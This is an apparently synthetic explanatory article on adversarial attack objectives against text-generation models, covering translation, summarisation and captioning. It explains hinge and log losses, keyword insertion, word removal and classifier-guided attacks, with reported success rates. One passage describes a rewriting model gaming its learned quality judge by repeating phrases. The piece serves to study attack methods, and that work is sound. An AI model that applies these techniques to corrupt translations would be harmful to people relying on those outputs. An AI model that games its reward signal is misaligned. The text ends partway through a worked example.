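# Adversarial attack objectives for text generation models

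## What makes a text-generating model hard to attack?

An adversarial attack slightly changes a machine-learning model's input to make its output wrong. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the model gives the picture a different label. Translation and summarisation models produce sentences, which can be wrong in many ways, most of them harmless. An attacker therefore has to decide which errors count as success and express that decision as an attack objective, a function that a computer can minimise.

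A mistranslation in 2017 shows why it matters which failure an attacker aims for. On 15 October, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. People had used bulldozers in attacks before, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post. Israeli police arrested the man, questioned him and released him after a few hours.

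Nobody had tampered with the caption, and the cause of the error remains unclear. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, noted that the Arabic phrases for "good morning" and "attack them" differ by one letter. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) doubted this explanation, because the one-letter neighbour they identified means "slaughter", which is not quite what the software produced. One of them also found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb that does mean attacking in the morning. The case is therefore weak evidence about single-letter edits. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, use it to make a point that holds whatever caused the error, which is that "attack them" is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle"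 would be. Anyone who reads "fish bicycle" can see that the software has failed. But a score that counts matching words gives both phrases zero, because neither shares a word with the correct translation.

### How the model produces a sentence

A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence of tokens and writes another. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A common vocabulary size for a translation model is 8,000 to 32,000 word pieces (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The model replaces each input token with its embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. An encoder turns the embeddings into an internal representation of the whole input. A decoder then produces the output one token at a time, using that representation and the tokens it has already produced.

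At each output position $t$ the decoder computes a score, the logit $z_t^{(i)}$, for every item $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(z_t^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp(z_t^{(j)})}$$

Softmax preserves order, so the item with the largest logit also has the largest probability. An attacker who wants a certain word at a certain position only needs that word's logit to beat all the others, which is why many attack losses compare logits and never compute a probability. The probability of a complete output $y$ given an input $x$ is a product over positions:

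$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The decoder computes each token's probability from the input and the tokens before it. If an edit to the input changes the third output word, the decoder predicts the fourth from a different prefix, and all later words may change too. This helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the output, but makes it harder to change a single word and leave the rest alone.

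Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and it can miss the most probable sentence. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with the words "yes" and "ok". The first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "yes"; the best continuation from there has probability 0.4, for a total of 0.20. Starting with "ok" would have led to "ok ok", at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the $k$ best partial outputs alive at each step, with $k$ usually between 5 and 10 for translation. (The gain can be small: *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes a translator that already did well with $k = 1$ and got most of the benefit at $k = 2$.)

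Beam search also makes it harder for an attacker to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input number would change the loss. An attacker can't compute gradients through beam search unless someone has built the model to allow it. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed theirs on a greedy decoder, even when the translation model they attacked used a beam of four.

### What the attacker can see, and what the scores count

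An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two on a German-to-English translator. Both attackers tried to remove one chosen word from the translation, using the same four kinds of character edit. In successful attacks, the white-box attacker changed 1.9 characters on average, while the black-box attacker changed 6.5. The black-box attacker also needed about four times as many queries. It picked its edits at random, though, so a better black-box search might close some of the gap.

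Researchers mostly measure the damage by scoring how much the model's output overlaps with a reference text. BLEU takes the sequences of one to four words in a candidate translation, calculates what share of each length also occurs in a reference translation, combines the shares and penalises candidates that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters, and measures both how much of the candidate occurs in the reference and how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, where the reference is "witness for the past", the chrF score is 0.86 for "witness of the past" and 0.62 for "past witness". ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, also counts shared word sequences, but emphasises how much of the reference the candidate recovers.

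None of these scores measures harm. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on attacking translation and summarisation models, gives the German sentence "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten", in which a policeman helps protesters keep their assembly orderly. Replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) means that he arrests them instead, although eight of the nine words still match.

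The meaning of a score also depends on which texts it compares. Ebrahimi and colleagues report BLEU for the translations, so a low score means a strong attack. Cheng and colleagues report BLEU between the clean and adversarial inputs, where a high score means the attacker changed little.

### Counting the outputs

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input, and an attacker can change every number by an amount too small for anyone to see. The classifier then picks one label from a limited set, with 10 labels for the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and 1,000 for the photographs in ImageNet.

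The smallest change an attacker can make to text is to alter a character or a word, and a reader may notice even that. White-box access does not remove this difficulty, because a point close to a word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Cheng and colleagues tried changing the embeddings freely and then rounding each one to the nearest real word, but all 100 of their attempts to force a keyword into a summary this way failed.

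On the output side the numbers grow very fast. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000 outputs of length one, about a billion of length two, and for length ten

$$32{,}000^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{45}$$

The translation models that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked had even larger vocabularies, of 49,000 to 69,000 words. Nearly all possible output sequences are gibberish to which a trained model gives practically no probability, so counting them all exaggerates the attacker's problem. But the number that remain is still huge, and a good part of them are correct. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) argues that it makes little sense to treat each image caption as its own class, because two captions can say the same thing in different words.

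The simplest goal an attacker might set is to make the output wrong, but a program cannot test for wrongness without some judge of meaning. In practice, the goal becomes making the output different or lowering its BLEU score. Both are untargeted attacks, meaning they don't aim for a particular change, and both are too easy. Changing one "the" or "a" is enough to make the output different. Cheng and colleagues left this goal out of their experiments because their method could easily reach 100% success on it.

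Ebrahimi and colleagues found that random character edits lower a translator's BLEU score nearly as much as optimised ones. Their translator scored about 32 on clean German text with beam search. They then made one edit to every word and decoded greedily. Replacing characters chosen by gradient lowered the score to 4.5, and random replacements lowered it to 6.9. When the edit was a swap of two neighbouring characters, random swaps lowered the score slightly more than gradient-chosen ones, to 4.7 compared with 4.9. On a system this brittle, a fall in BLEU hardly distinguishes a strong attack from a weak one, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue for judging attacks by specific goals.

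At the other extreme, an attack can require an exact sentence, which is more than most attackers need. Someone who wants a greeting to read as a threat would accept "attack them", "hurt them" or dozens of other wordings, and each additional required word is another condition that the same few edits must meet. There are also some sentences a model cannot generate from any input. Chen and colleagues observe that a captioning model whose training data contained no passive sentences cannot generate one. If an attack fails to make such a model produce a passive sentence, that is not evidence that the model is robust.

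Researchers have mostly pursued goals between these extremes, such as making the output differ from the clean one at every position, making it include a chosen word, or removing a chosen word from it.

### The general form of the objective

Cheng and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta) + \lambda R(\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, as a series of embeddings, and $\delta$ is the change to it. The loss $L$ is low when the model's output shows the failure and high when the output is far from showing it. $R$ measures the size of the change, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to $L$. If $\lambda$ is small, minimisation can lead to a heavily altered input that causes the failure. If $\lambda$ is large, the solution may leave the input almost unchanged, so that the attack fails.

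No value of $\lambda$ is right in general. Chen and colleagues instead multiply the loss by a constant $c$, which controls the same trade-off. They search for a suitable $c$ for each image, starting at 1, multiplying by ten until the attack works, and then narrowing the range. A hard limit can also replace $R$. For their word-specific attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues allow edits to at most 20% of the characters in the text and look for the best result within that limit.

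$R$ measures distance, but a small edit can still change the input's meaning. If an edit turns the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), a translation that mentions nudity is correct. An attack is valid only if the model should still give the original output for the changed input, in the respect being tested. Ebrahimi and colleagues guard against changes like "Nacht" to "nackt" by rejecting any edit that produces another word in the model's vocabulary.

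Every attack combines three choices: the failure the attacker wants, the changes allowed, and the search method. A published success rate reflects all three. If it is low, the model may be robust, but the goal may also have been unreachable, the permitted edits too few, or the search too weak to find an edit that would have worked. Ebrahimi and colleagues vary these choices fairly cleanly. They use the same character edits throughout, change the loss to target a different failure, and search more thoroughly for the harder goals.

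### Show-and-Fool

Chen and colleagues had already designed an objective of this form for Show-and-Fool, their 2017 attack on image captioning. A captioning model has the same kind of decoder as a translation model, but its input is an image, which an attacker can change continuously. Captioning is therefore a useful comparison with translation, because it also has a vast output space but lacks the discrete input.

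They defined one objective for a whole caption and another for keywords. For a target caption $S = (S_1, \ldots, S_N)$, where $S_1$ is only a start symbol, and an image $I$, one version of the loss is the negative log-probability of the caption:

$$L(I + \delta) = -\sum_{t=2}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I + \delta, S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

A second version works on logits and stops pushing on a word once it leads its rivals by a set margin. The keyword objective requires only that one or more given words turn up somewhere in the caption, in any order. (*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) later gave one formulation for both complete and partial target captions.)

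On 1,000 photographs, the whole-caption attack with the logit loss produced the target caption word for word in 95.8% of cases. In one case, the model captioned a picture of a stop sign as a teddy bear on a bed. Even the failures were close to their targets, which suggests that exact match is a strict criterion. The keyword attack succeeded on 97.1% of images with one keyword and 96.0% with three. The average distortion was 1.59 for one keyword, 2.21 for a whole caption and 2.63 for three keywords, so targeting fewer words did not always mean a smaller change to the image. Chen and colleagues had warned that the keyword goal is awkward to optimise, even though it leaves the model more freedom.

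The 95.8% success rate cannot be generalized to arbitrary sentences, because every target was a caption that the model had already generated for another photograph and could therefore produce. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers, and they attribute this to both the discrete input and the almost infinite output space. The captioning model also had an almost infinite output space, yet attacks with exact target captions almost always succeeded. This suggests that the discrete input is the bigger obstacle, although the comparison is loose because the two attacks differ in task, model and choice of target.

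Chen and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary classifier attack would have been enough. They ran two standard attacks on the captioning model's image classifier alone, and both made it choose the target label every time. They then gave the altered images to the full captioning model and counted a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or its broader categories, such as "food" for broccoli. Even by that lenient test, the two attacks succeeded on only 34.5% and 22.4% of images. Fooling the component that processes the input did not reliably control the output sentence. The losses designed since then for translation and summarisation models act on the decoder's scores.

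## How can a loss push the output away from the clean one?

An untargeted attacker can borrow a loss from the model's own training. Developers train a translation model by adjusting its parameters until it gives correct translations a high probability. The quantity they minimise is the log-loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct translation $y$ given the input $x$:

$$J(x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

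The attacker leaves the parameters alone and edits the input to make $J$ as large as possible.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with single-character edits. They used the gradient to estimate how much each possible edit would raise $J$, so they could rank the edits after one forward and one backward pass. The estimates are rough. For character replacements in the German test set, their correlation with the true increase in loss was 0.61.

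The table shows the German scores given earlier alongside those for French and Czech. All are BLEU scores after one edit to every word, so lower numbers mean more damage. "Guided" edits follow the gradient.

| Edit | French, guided | French, random | German, guided | German, random | Czech, guided | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
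| Insert a character | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Delete a character | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap two neighbours | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

Guided edits did more damage in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the gap was larger than one BLEU point in only four. Random swaps did slightly more damage than guided ones in Czech and German. The gradient helps most with replacements, because the attacker must choose a new character from the whole alphabet as well as a position, while swaps and deletions require only a position. A tighter limit on edits might have shown a larger difference between the two attackers, since one edit per word ruins the translation either way.

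Researchers kept using this loss anyway. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes an attack that maximises the same log-loss while limiting how much the input can change. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) divide the loss by the length of the translation and add terms that keep the input fluent and close to the original, so their improvements all concern the input. The usual measure of success hasn't changed much either. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports that its attack halves the translation's BLEU score on average while keeping the semantic similarity between the original and altered inputs above 0.85.

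### Words that are already wrong

The log-loss has no upper limit, which can lead an attacker to waste edits. Suppose the correct translation has two words. After some edits, the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 at position 1 and 0.01 at position 2. It will probably still get the first word right but almost certainly get the second wrong. With natural logarithms, the log-loss is 0.105 + 4.605, or about 4.71.

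The attacker now has two possible edits. One lowers the second word's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001. This raises the log-loss to 9.32, but the output probably stays the same because the second word was already wrong. The other lowers the first word's probability from 0.9 to 0.3. This may well change the first word, but it raises the log-loss only to 5.81. An attacker who maximises the log-loss therefore picks the edit that is less likely to change the output.

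Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, maximise a different function of the same probabilities. With $\hat{x}$ for the adversarial input, it is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x}, y) = \sum_{t} \log\big(1 - P(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the model makes an error at position $t$, given the correct words before it. The term is very negative when the model is sure of the correct word, and rises towards its upper limit of zero as that word becomes improbable. In the example above, the starting value is −2.31. The useless edit raises it to −2.30 and the useful one to −0.37, so an attacker using this loss picks the useful edit.

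The derivatives show that this holds in general. If $p$ is the probability of the correct word and $z$ is its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial z} = -p$$

The log-loss pushes harder against a word as the model assigns it less probability, whereas Michel and colleagues' loss pushes hardest against words the model still gets right, and its push fades once the model no longer predicts them.

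Because a sum of logs is the log of a product, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the log of $\prod_t (1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct word at position $t$. This product is large only if the model is likely to err at every position, and it stays small if $p_t$ is close to 1 at even one position. In effect, the loss pushes towards an output that is wrong everywhere.

Both losses compute each word's probability from the correct words before it, but a real decoder continues from the words it has actually produced. After the decoder's first error, the later terms in the loss therefore assume preceding words that differ from the real output. The decoder may recover or make much worse errors, and the loss does not measure either outcome. Computing the loss this way is convenient, though, because the attacker can compute every term at once without generating a translation.

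Michel and colleagues tested their loss on twelve models that translate into English. Half were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, and half were Transformers, the design behind current language models. The attacker could replace up to three words or word pieces in a sentence. With no further restriction on the replacements, the chrF score against the reference translation fell by 24% to 27% for all twelve models. The researchers preferred chrF to BLEU because it agreed better with human ratings of similarity. On the English side, its correlation with those ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for BLEU.

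A score against a reference can still miss obvious damage to the clean output. In one example, the French input is "C'était en Juillet 1969" and the model's clean output is "This was in July 1969". With two input words misspelled, the model produced "This is. in 1969". The month had disappeared, but the measured drop in quality was zero. The reference translation was "This is from July, 1969", and the damaged output probably made up for the lost month by matching "This is".

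### The non-overlapping loss

Cheng and colleagues did without the reference and compared the new output directly with the clean one. In their non-overlapping attack, the output has to differ from the clean output at every position. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_M$ be the words of the clean output, and let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the logit of word $i$ at position $t$ when the model reads the adversarial input. The clean word at position $t$ loses its place if some other word has a larger logit:

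$$z_t^{(s_t)} < \max_{i \neq s_t} z_t^{(i)}$$

The loss adds up how far each position is from meeting this condition:

$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{i \neq s_t} z_t^{(i)}\Big\}$$

The attacker minimises this sum. Each term is positive while the clean word leads and negative once a rival has overtaken it, but never falls below $-\epsilon$. This makes it a hinge loss, which falls until the wanted result leads by a set margin and then stays flat. The attacker chooses the margin $\epsilon$, which is zero or positive.

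In this example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the clean output has two words. At position 1, the clean word has a logit of 5.0 and its best rival has 3.5, so the term is the difference, 1.5. At position 2, the clean word has 2.0 and its best rival has 2.6. The difference is −0.6, which is below the floor of $-\epsilon$, so the term is −0.5. The total is 1.0.

Without the floor, the total would be 0.9, and the attacker could lower it to −3.5 by increasing the rival's lead at position 2 to 5.0, without displacing the first clean word. With the floor, only progress at position 1 lowers the total. Suppose the next edit lowers the clean word's score at position 1 to 4.0 and raises its rival's to 4.2. Both clean words now score below their rivals, and the total is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. The attacker can still lower the total at position 1 until the rival leads by 0.5 and the total reaches its minimum of −1.0.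 According to Cheng and colleagues, a larger $\epsilon$ gives more confident outputs and a higher success rate, but the attack takes more iterations.

An attack can fail even when the total loss is negative. In a ten-word output, nine positions at −0.5 and one at +1.0 add up to −3.5, but the clean word survives at the +1.0 position, so the attacker has to check the actual output. Even if every clean word has a lower logit than some other word at its position, the output is only guaranteed to change under greedy decoding. Cheng and colleagues set a beam size of five for their summariser, and beam search can select a word that didn't have the largest logit at its position.

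### Success rates

The models in these experiments were word-level LSTMs. Cheng and colleagues trained the summariser on 380,000 examples from Gigaword, a collection of news text, and the English-to-German translator on 453,000 sentence pairs. They tested the summariser on Gigaword and two sets of news sentences, DUC2003 and DUC2004, and the translator on Multi30k, a set of image descriptions.

| Test set | Inputs attacked | Average length in words | Success rate | Words changed | BLEU between clean and adversarial inputs |
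|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, summarisation | 1,000 | 30.1 | 86.0% | 2.17 | 0.828 |
| DUC2003, summarisation | 624 | 35.5 | 85.2% | 2.90 | 0.774 |
| DUC2004, summarisation | 500 | 35.6 | 84.2% | 2.50 | 0.816 |
| Multi30k, translation | 500 | 11.5 | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |

The BLEU scores here compare inputs, so they say nothing about the quality of the outputs.

Translation has the highest success rate in the table, 89.4%, but also by far the largest edits. The attack changed 3.5 words in a sentence of 11.5, or about 30%, whereas the summarisation attacks changed 7% or 8%. The BLEU score of 0.349 also reflects these larger edits. Replacing a third of a sentence's words would often make its correct translation very different too, so the translation success rate is weaker evidence of a fault than the summarisation results, at least until someone checks what the new inputs mean.

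### A shifted sentence passes

Cheng and colleagues define the non-overlapping attack as one whose output shares no words with the original output. Their loss and their test of success are both weaker, because they compare the outputs position by position and so count a word as removed even if it has only moved to another position.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The clean summary of a news sentence is "floods on yangtze river continue". After two changes to the input, the summariser produced "flooding in water recedes in river". "River" moved from fourth place to sixth, so the attack counts as a success. In another example, "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world". Three of the five words in the new summary come from the old one, each moved four places to the left. The only non-overlapping translation in the paper has the same problem. "Ein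 Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) became "Kinder sind in der Wasser", followed by a hyphen and a marker for an unknown word, with "Wasser" one place further along.

These outputs also changed in other ways, but the criterion doesn't require that. If the summariser had produced "the floods on yangtze river continue", every word would have moved one place to the right and the attack would have succeeded, with no change in meaning. If it had produced "floods on yangtze river end", the summary would have been false, but the attack would have failed because four of the five words were still in place. Cheng and colleagues' success rates don't show how many successes are mostly shifts. Three of the four non-overlapping examples they print share a word with the clean output, but four hand-picked examples can't support an estimate.

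A loss could match the stated definition by lowering the probability of every clean word at every position. It would then have to keep words such as "a" and "the" out of the output, which is difficult in English and has little to do with meaning.

The clean and attacked summaries in the fourth example have no words in common, but neither is clearly wrong. The article says that the Yugoslav president has ordered most of his army units back to barracks and may well avoid an attack by NATO. The clean summary is "milosevic orders army back to barracks". After the attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the summariser produced "nato may not attack kosovo", which is a fair account of the other half of the article.

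### Measuring distance in meaning

Overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF would score a shifted sentence as similar to the original, since they match words or characters wherever they occur. But they would still count a good paraphrase as damage. An attacker who wants to change the meaning needs a loss that includes some measure of meaning, and researchers have tried several since 2023.

In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) used a classifier as the judge. Their attack, ACT, feeds the translation to a classifier that labels it, for example, as a positive or negative film review. The attack aims to change the label. If $z$ is the original class and $w'_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$ on the new translation, the attack needs

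$$\max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2$$

This is the same comparison as in the non-overlapping loss, with classes in place of words. ACT also requires a BLEU score below 0.4 between the old and new translations. It replaces words and checks the results, so it needs the translator's outputs and the classifier's logits but no gradients.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues then measured how often several attacks changed the class, using a second classifier that had played no part in the attack. On English film reviews translated into French, two versions of ACT did so in 40% and 38% of cases, TransFool in 10%, and an untargeted version of Cheng and colleagues' Seq2Sick in 2%. The second ACT version and Seq2Sick changed the wording by similar amounts, with BLEU scores of 46 and 42 against the clean translations, but the ACT version changed the sentiment far more often. Seq2Sick was not designed to change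 sentiment, so its low rate doesn't make it a poor attack on its own terms, but the result shows that an output can lose much of its wording and keep its sentiment.

The margin also mattered here. When ACT stopped as soon as the label changed, the second classifier confirmed the change in only 28% of cases. Requiring a margin of 2 raised this to 38%, and adding the BLEU condition raised it to 40%. Success rates were lower, between 7% and 23%, on news articles with topic labels, which have more classes.

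An attack like this can also succeed when the translation is correct but the classifier mislabels it. The edited review "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting" received an accurate French translation, which the classifier labeled positive. To find out how common this was, Sadrizadeh and colleagues asked French speakers to judge the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks. They report 71.3% agreement and conclude that the annotators mostly agreed with the classifier. But they describe the figure as agreement with the dataset's labels, which predate the attack. If that description is right, most of the 80 translations kept their original sentiment, and the annotators mostly disagreed with the classifier. The human evaluation therefore doesn't show how many of ACT's successes are mistranslations.

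Even a perfect classifier detects only the distinctions it was built for. A sentiment classifier would miss a wrong date or a wrong name. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, used a more general judge called CometKiwi, a model that predicts the quality of a translation from the source sentence and the translation alone. They trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translators would do worse on them. The training method, GRPO, compares several rewrites of the same sentence and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The main part of the score is

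$$r(x, x') = \text{clip}\big(5 \cdot (Q(x) - Q(x')),\, -2,\, 2\big)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the predicted quality of the translation of the original sentence $x$, and $Q(x')$ is the same for the rewrite $x'$. The clip function cuts off values outside the range from −2 to 2. Like the floor in the hinge loss, it stops the reward from growing, in this case once the predicted quality has fallen by 0.4. Other terms reward rewrites that are grammatical and similar to the original in length and meaning.

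This score fixes two faults of the earlier losses, to the extent that CometKiwi's predictions are accurate. It does not reward a correct translation that only changes the wording or word order. It also does not reward a correct translation of an input whose meaning has changed, because CometKiwi compares the new translation with the new input. On a 2025 test set, the average predicted quality of two systems' translations into Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48. It was 0.64 when the same language model was only prompted for harder sentences, without training. Ten German speakers also rated translations into German, a language not used in training, and their average rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100.

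The rewrites go well beyond small edits, though. Zogaj and colleagues wanted harder test sentences for translators and did not explicitly aim to keep the meaning. In one rewrite, an "attempt to flog poshness to the little people" becomes a "swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people into mixing with them.

An optimiser can also exploit a learned judge's errors. As training went on, the rewriting model repeated phrases that reliably scored well, and by step 3,500 the pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times in its output. Zogaj and colleagues used the version from step 2,000 instead. They also trained a model against Sentinel, which uses only the source text to predict how hard it is to translate. Sentinel rated this model's rewrites the hardest of all, but CometKiwi's average score for the translations rose slightly, from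 0.63 to 0.66.

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, had better results with Sentinel. They used its gradient to replace tokens one at a time, with extra loss terms for grammar, and then picked the most fluent candidate. Across three translation models and five target languages, the average score on another learned measure, xCOMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.88. Annotators also found the translations worse. It isn't clear why Sentinel was useful in this study but misleading in the other, since the search methods, texts and measures of quality all differed. Kalikman and colleagues also included no loss term to preserve the original sentence's meaning. In their example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today", so comparing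 its translation with the clean output would be pointless.

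## How can a loss put a chosen word into the output, or take one out?

An attacker can target one word by applying the log-loss to that word alone. For a word $t$ in the clean translation, let $J(x, t)$ be the negative log of the probability that the model gives $t$ at its position. Ebrahimi and colleagues remove $t$ by editing the input to maximise $J(x, t)$, which makes the word less probable. To replace it with another word $t'$, they maximise $-J(x, t')$, which makes the new word more probable. They rank character edits by gradient, as in their untargeted attack, and change only the loss.

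One German example is about a woman named Auguste who entered a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. The model translated her name as "Augustine" in the original sentence, but as "Rutgers" when the attacker misspelled it as "Afuiguste". The rest of the translation stayed the same, including two existing errors, 1931 for 1901 and France for Frankfurt. In a replacement attack, the attacker changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the translation then described a man as a psychopath instead of a therapist.

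The gradient helps much more with removing a word than it did with untargeted damage. The earlier gap between the two German attackers also appeared in French and Czech. Across the three languages, the guided attacker changed 1.5 to 1.9 characters on average to remove a word, and the random attacker changed 5.3 to 7.7. If the random attacker failed on the harder sentences, its average leaves them out, and the real gap is wider. The guided attacker also made fewer queries, 1,200 to 2,300 per language compared with 6,100 to 8,900. These are presumably totals, since each test set has about 1,100 sentences, so the guided attacker would have made one or two queries per sentence and the random one between five and eight. The running times were similar because the guided attacker also has to compute and sort gradients.

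### Leaving the rest of the sentence alone

Neither loss includes a term for the other words in the translation. An edit that removes $t$ and turns everything else into gibberish can score as well as one that removes $t$ cleanly, so Ebrahimi and colleagues check the rest of the sentence afterwards. They imagine a perfect attack, whose output $T_p$ is the clean translation $T$ with only the target word changed. For a removal, an unknown-word marker takes its place, and for a replacement, the new word does. The real attack, with output $T_{\text{adv}}$, succeeds if

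$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. A higher $\alpha$ tolerates less collateral damage.

The division is there because even a perfect attack lowers BLEU. In a ten-word translation without repeated words, changing only the fifth word leaves matches for nine of the ten single words, seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and three of the seven runs of four. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these shares, which is 0.66. If the attack also changes the sixth word, BLEU falls to 0.53, and its ratio to 0.66 is 0.80. If the extra change falls on the ninth word, it breaks more of the remaining runs, and the ratio is 0.60. The measure therefore penalises scattered changes more than the same number of adjacent ones.

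Under the formula as printed, an attack that did nothing would also count as a success. An unchanged translation has a BLEU of 1 against itself, which gives a ratio of 1.52 in this example. An evaluator has to check separately that the target word has been removed, and Ebrahimi and colleagues presumably did.

In one of their printed examples, the German sentence "In den letzten Jahren hat sie sich zu einer sichtbaren Feministin entwickelt" says that a woman has become a visible feminist in recent years. When the attacker changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", only the last word of the translation changed, from "feminist" to "ruin", for a ratio of 1.00. In another, the attack removed a swear word that the clean translation had repeated three times. It had to disturb more of the sentence, and its ratio was 0.52.

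### Likely and unlikely words

Some words are much harder to insert than others. At any position, a translation model gives most of its vocabulary almost no probability, so an attacker who picked target words at random would mostly fail. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead aim for the $n$-th most likely word at the target position. Their success rate with $n = 100$ was less than a tenth of their rate with $n = 2$, even though they searched more thoroughly when replacing words than when removing them, keeping the five best sequences of edits at each step.

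The edits also become easier to notice. To replace "competition" with its 100th most likely alternative, "throwaway", the attacker had to change "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". The output then had a "throwaway planet" between states, and "like it used to be" became "as it used to be", giving a ratio of 0.70.

A real-world attacker can't choose the target word's rank, $n$. Someone who wants a greeting to contain "attack" has to accept whatever rank the model gives that word, and a harmful word may well rank low in a harmless sentence. Success rates for $n = 2$ show how easily an attack can change a model's close decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often an attacker could insert a word of their own choice.

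### A keyword anywhere in the output

Ebrahimi and colleagues' replacement loss fixes the position of the new word. In the keyword attack that Cheng and colleagues designed for Seq2Sick, the chosen words may appear anywhere in the output, in any order. The loss starts from the gap between a keyword $k$ and its best rival at position $t$:

$$g_t(k) = \max_{i \neq k} z_t^{(i)} - z_t^{(k)}$$

The gap $g_t(k)$ is positive when some other word has a larger logit than the keyword, and negative when the keyword has the largest logit. The hinge term, $\max\{-\epsilon, g_t(k)\}$, swaps the two logits in the non-overlapping loss's hinge term because the attacker now wants the keyword to have the largest logit.

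Adding this term over all positions would reward a sentence that repeats the keyword from beginning to end. One appearance is enough, so the loss takes the smallest term:

$$L = \min_{t} \max\{-\epsilon,\; g_t(k)\}$$

The attacker works on the position where the keyword is closest to winning, and that position can change after each edit. For several keywords, which make up the set $K$, the loss adds up one such minimum for each:

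$$L = \sum_{k \in K} \min_{t} \max\{-\epsilon,\; g_t(k)\}$$

Chen and colleagues, four of whom also helped design Seq2Sick, had used the same loss for captions in Show-and-Fool. Each of the decoder's logits depends on the preceding words, but the attacker doesn't know in advance what sentence will surround the keyword. They therefore started with the clean caption as the preceding words. After every five optimisation steps, they replaced it with the model's new caption for the altered image, so that the keyword and the sentence around it could change together.

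### Two keywords in one place

The sum treats each keyword separately, although two keywords can't occupy the same position. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision. Suppose the attacker wants both "dog" and "cat" in an output of three words, and these are the gaps:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| cat | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

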